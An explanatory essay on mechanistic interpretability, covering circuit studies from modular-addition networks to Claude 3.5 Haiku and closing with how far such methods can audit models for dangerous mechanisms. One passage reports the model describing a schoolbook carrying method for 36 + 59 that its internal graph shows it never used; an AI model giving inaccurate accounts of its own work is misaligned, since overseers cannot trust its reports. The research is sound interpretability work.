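They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher who saw only the test results could wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". The other methods gave similarly misleading results.

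| What they measured | What they found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| How often a transistor switched on, compared with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples shown had a direct role in setting it |
| Average activity in regions of the chip | Rhythms that looked like brain signals | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
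| Whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's | Several real influences | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers did not show up |
| Patterns across all the transistors at once | Signals matching the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | How the chip carries out instructions |

Jonas and Kording raise many of the obvious objections themselves. Brain cells are noisy and have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, while a small team designed this chip in a few years. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. A stronger objection is that they recorded the chip only while it was starting a game. They accept that they might have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single operation, such as one sum. Their study is therefore good evidence that a huge amount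 of data doesn't produce an explanation by itself, but weak evidence that a careful experimenter couldn't find one.

It is also a counterexample to step 4. The wiring diagram was complete enough to simulate the chip perfectly and find out what it would do in any game, but the diagram didn't show that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

### A network that adds on circles

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. One of its clearest successes is explaining a network that only adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer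 and over 200,000 weights, and the researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

They then worked out from the weights how it added. The network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn. The network uses five of these circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds *a* and *b* in four steps:

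1. It looks up the sine and cosine of the angles of *a* and *b* on each circle.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the angle of *a* + *b*. For the cosine, the rule is cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c*.
4. It adds up these cosines over the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

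The cosine is 1 when two angles coincide and smaller otherwise. In the example, 150 and 37 differ by exactly 113, so they coincide on every circle and 37 scores 5. The next number, 38, scores about −2. One circle would not be enough. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 45 lies almost on top of 37 and scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of a full turn. Over all five circles, 45 scores only about 1.4. (The real network counts some circles more than others, but the principle is the same.)

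Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Its performance got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything except those five. Replacing 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines did not change its accuracy.

The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. Early on, the network got all its training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it fairly suddenly became almost perfect on those too, an effect called grokking. The researchers measured how much the network relied on its five final frequencies at each stage. They found that the method with circles began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place well before the test results improved, so anyone watching only those results would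 have seen almost no change for thousands of passes. The results improved when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering.

Like the rule about odd and even numbers for the parity checker, this explanation is short, covers every input, and applies to cases nobody has tried. But it took a great deal of work by hand, and it didn't let the researchers predict when the sudden improvement would come. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), grokking is still the setting in which researchers have most fully used a finished explanation to follow a mechanism as it forms. The survey also describes a later theory in which memorised answers compete with a general method. The theory predicted that a network could lose its general method if researchers continued training it on much less data, and experiments confirmed this.

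### Clocks and pizzas

A complete explanation of one network may not apply to another like it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that small changes in design led to different methods. Some networks added the two angles, as Nanda's did, a method the researchers called the Clock. Others used a different method, called the Pizza, and a few used something more complicated.

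The Pizza method is easiest to follow on a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1. The point halfway along a straight line from 10 to 3 lies in the direction of the hour hand at half past twelve. The numbers 6 and 7 also make 1, and their halfway point lies in the opposite direction. The halfway point of every pair that makes 1 falls on the line through these two directions, so the network can find the sum from the slice of the face that contains the point. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because the halfway points of pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 are all at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, it got about 33 per cent of its answers right, and with three it got 91 per cent.

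Two later papers dispute that the methods are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Each circle narrows the answer to a few candidates, such as 37 and 45 in the earlier example, and only one candidate fits all the circles.

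Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and found that the internal activity of both formed the same disc-shaped pattern. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Gavin McCracken worked on both this paper and the paper discussed before it, so this one is not quite an independent check on the earlier result.

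All these researchers agree that the networks place numbers on circles and use several frequencies, but they disagree about how the networks combine the two numbers (step 2 above). The disagreement has lasted for years, even though the researchers could read every weight and the networks can only add.

### Tracing the steps in a large model

A large language model has far more weights than a small network trained for one task, and it performs many tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They could not interpret its neurons one by one, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things.

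The researchers therefore built a substitute, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model. It imitates the original model but replaces the neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". Where the substitute's activity differs from the original's, they add a correction they can't interpret.

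For a given prompt, software then draws a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Researchers remove the weakest connections, group related features by hand and label them. The result is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they turn a group of features up or down in that model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In their simplest example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Alongside this two-step route, the model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Other researchers have since found similar steps for questions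 about cities, states and capitals in small sets of a model's own neurons, without building a substitute model.

The graph for 36 + 59 had two pathways. One approximated the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method children learn at school, but the graph shows nothing like it. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learnt to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to do them by a separate process. So if a team asks an AI to explain a program it has written, the AI can give a plausible account of a method it never used.

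The last-digit features were also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One was active while the model was completing the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. This strongly supports the explanation, which correctly predicted the effect of a change in a quite different setting. But the researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

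The published examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to particular words, because they treat its attention, the part that moves information from one word to another, as given. A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations has since reported on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, that it replicated and extended the method. The method therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, but replication doesn't remove these gaps.

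### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain instead of explaining an existing one. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person has fewer paths to follow.

The researchers looked for the smallest part of each network, or "circuit", that could still do a simple task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

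*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have explanations. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights do, but the same was not true of the dense models tested. A weight in a dense model can contribute something different to each of many circuits, so it may have dozens of functions.

The designers of seL4 similarly wrote their kernel so that they could prove things about it. Neither approach explains systems built another way, and the models in general use are dense. OpenAI's researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between a dense model's activity and a sparse model's. These might help, but an explanation of the sparse model applies to the dense one only as far as the translation is accurate. Someone who can explain thousands of individual weights may still be unable to say how they work together,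 just as knowing what each transistor does is not enough to explain a microprocessor.

### Concepts that a model is ready to mention

A more recent method looks for concepts that are active inside a model and ready for it to put into words, even if it hasn't mentioned them. It doesn't trace the whole path to an answer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a piece of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. They called the set of patterns it finds the J-space.

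Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the patterns in a model's J-space to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities.

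Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work, comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged questions with the team in May and June, while the team was still revising the report, partly in response to them. The work therefore received more scrutiny before publication than most company research does, but the experiments were not independently repeated as part of this exchange.

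A maker who examines the J-space learns more about the model's present state than about what produced it. An engineer who sees that "France" is active there knows something useful about what the model may do next, but still doesn't know how the model got from the user's question to France. Most of what the model does, including ordinary grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't depend on the J-space.

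### Several explanations for one network

All this research assumes that there is an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain explanations that people can extract. But they add that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is roughly that people can understand the explanations that networks contain.

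A network's behavior may also have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They applied the field's strict tests, including whether an explanation correctly predicts the effects of interfering with the network. Many different circuits in one network passed perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

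Two different explanations of a network can pass the same tests. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and a unit inside it adds the inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. One researcher says the network counts the 1s and checks whether the count is one. Another says it works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first is true. Both explanations fit all four possible pairs of inputs, and both correctly predict that the output will be 0 if someone forces the unit's value to 2.

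These two researchers might agree that they are describing the same thing in different words, much as the electrician and the programmer could both be right about the parity checker. The problem is more serious when explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of a network. A company that wants to remove a dangerous behaviour then has to decide which part to change, even though both explanations may have passed every test. A version of this problem also occurs in large models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits is that different analyses can produce different ones for the same behaviour.

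When a machine is studied from outside, Moore's theorem also leaves several answers that fit all the evidence, but those answers are different machines that would eventually behave differently. In Méloux's case, everyone examines the same machine and agrees on every number in it. If two explanations match the network on every input and every test, no later output can decide between them. Looking inside the network removes Moore's uncertainty about which machine it is, but researchers can still be unsure how best to explain it.

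Even when any valid explanation would do, finding one may take an unreasonable amount of time. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many questions about circuits are intractable even for one of the simplest types of network, and that for many of them an approximate answer is no easier to get. A network with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² (about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴) possible groups, so nobody can find the smallest sufficient group by testing them all.

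These results, like Gold's on finding the smallest machine that fits a record, concern worst cases. Nanda's network also had 512 neurons, but the researchers didn't have to test every group because they noticed that its activity repeated at regular intervals. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions are tractable, and researchers can aim for those. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers automated methods of finding circuits with provable guarantees. Still, the results suggest that researchers shouldn't expect one fast method to explain every network.

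### Whether understanding is catching up

Some researchers think these methods will close most of the gap. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic admitted around the same time that understanding "lags far behind" what models can do. The best evidence for optimism is that explanations have passed demanding tests. Replacing Texas with California inside a model changed its answer to Sacramento, and grandmasters improved at chess by studying concepts taken from inside AlphaZero. In 2023 the outstanding success was explaining a network that could only add, and by 2025 researchers could follow some of the steps in a commercial model.

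Others expect understanding to stay partial. In a May 2025 commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argued that a model too large to fit on most computers probably can't be explained in detail briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that researchers should study such systems from the top down. Lindsey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view, although they are more hopeful. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and almost every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working in parallel.

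The optimists' evidence consists mostly of answers to narrow questions, such as whether the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. The evidence is strong on those questions, and such answers will probably become more common. The pessimists are probably right that nobody will have an explanation of a large model that is both complete and simple enough to hold in mind. Size alone doesn't prove this, because a very large network could in principle follow a simple rule, but the parallel mechanisms in Claude suggest that language models don't. The estimate of a quarter is informal and comes from one model released in October 2024, so it can't show whether the share is rising.

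A company may not need a complete explanation of a model to check it for danger, but it needs to know how much its methods miss. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and has a method that would find one a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the method would have to find about 91 per cent of them. Lindsey and colleagues say that a clean result from their method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.
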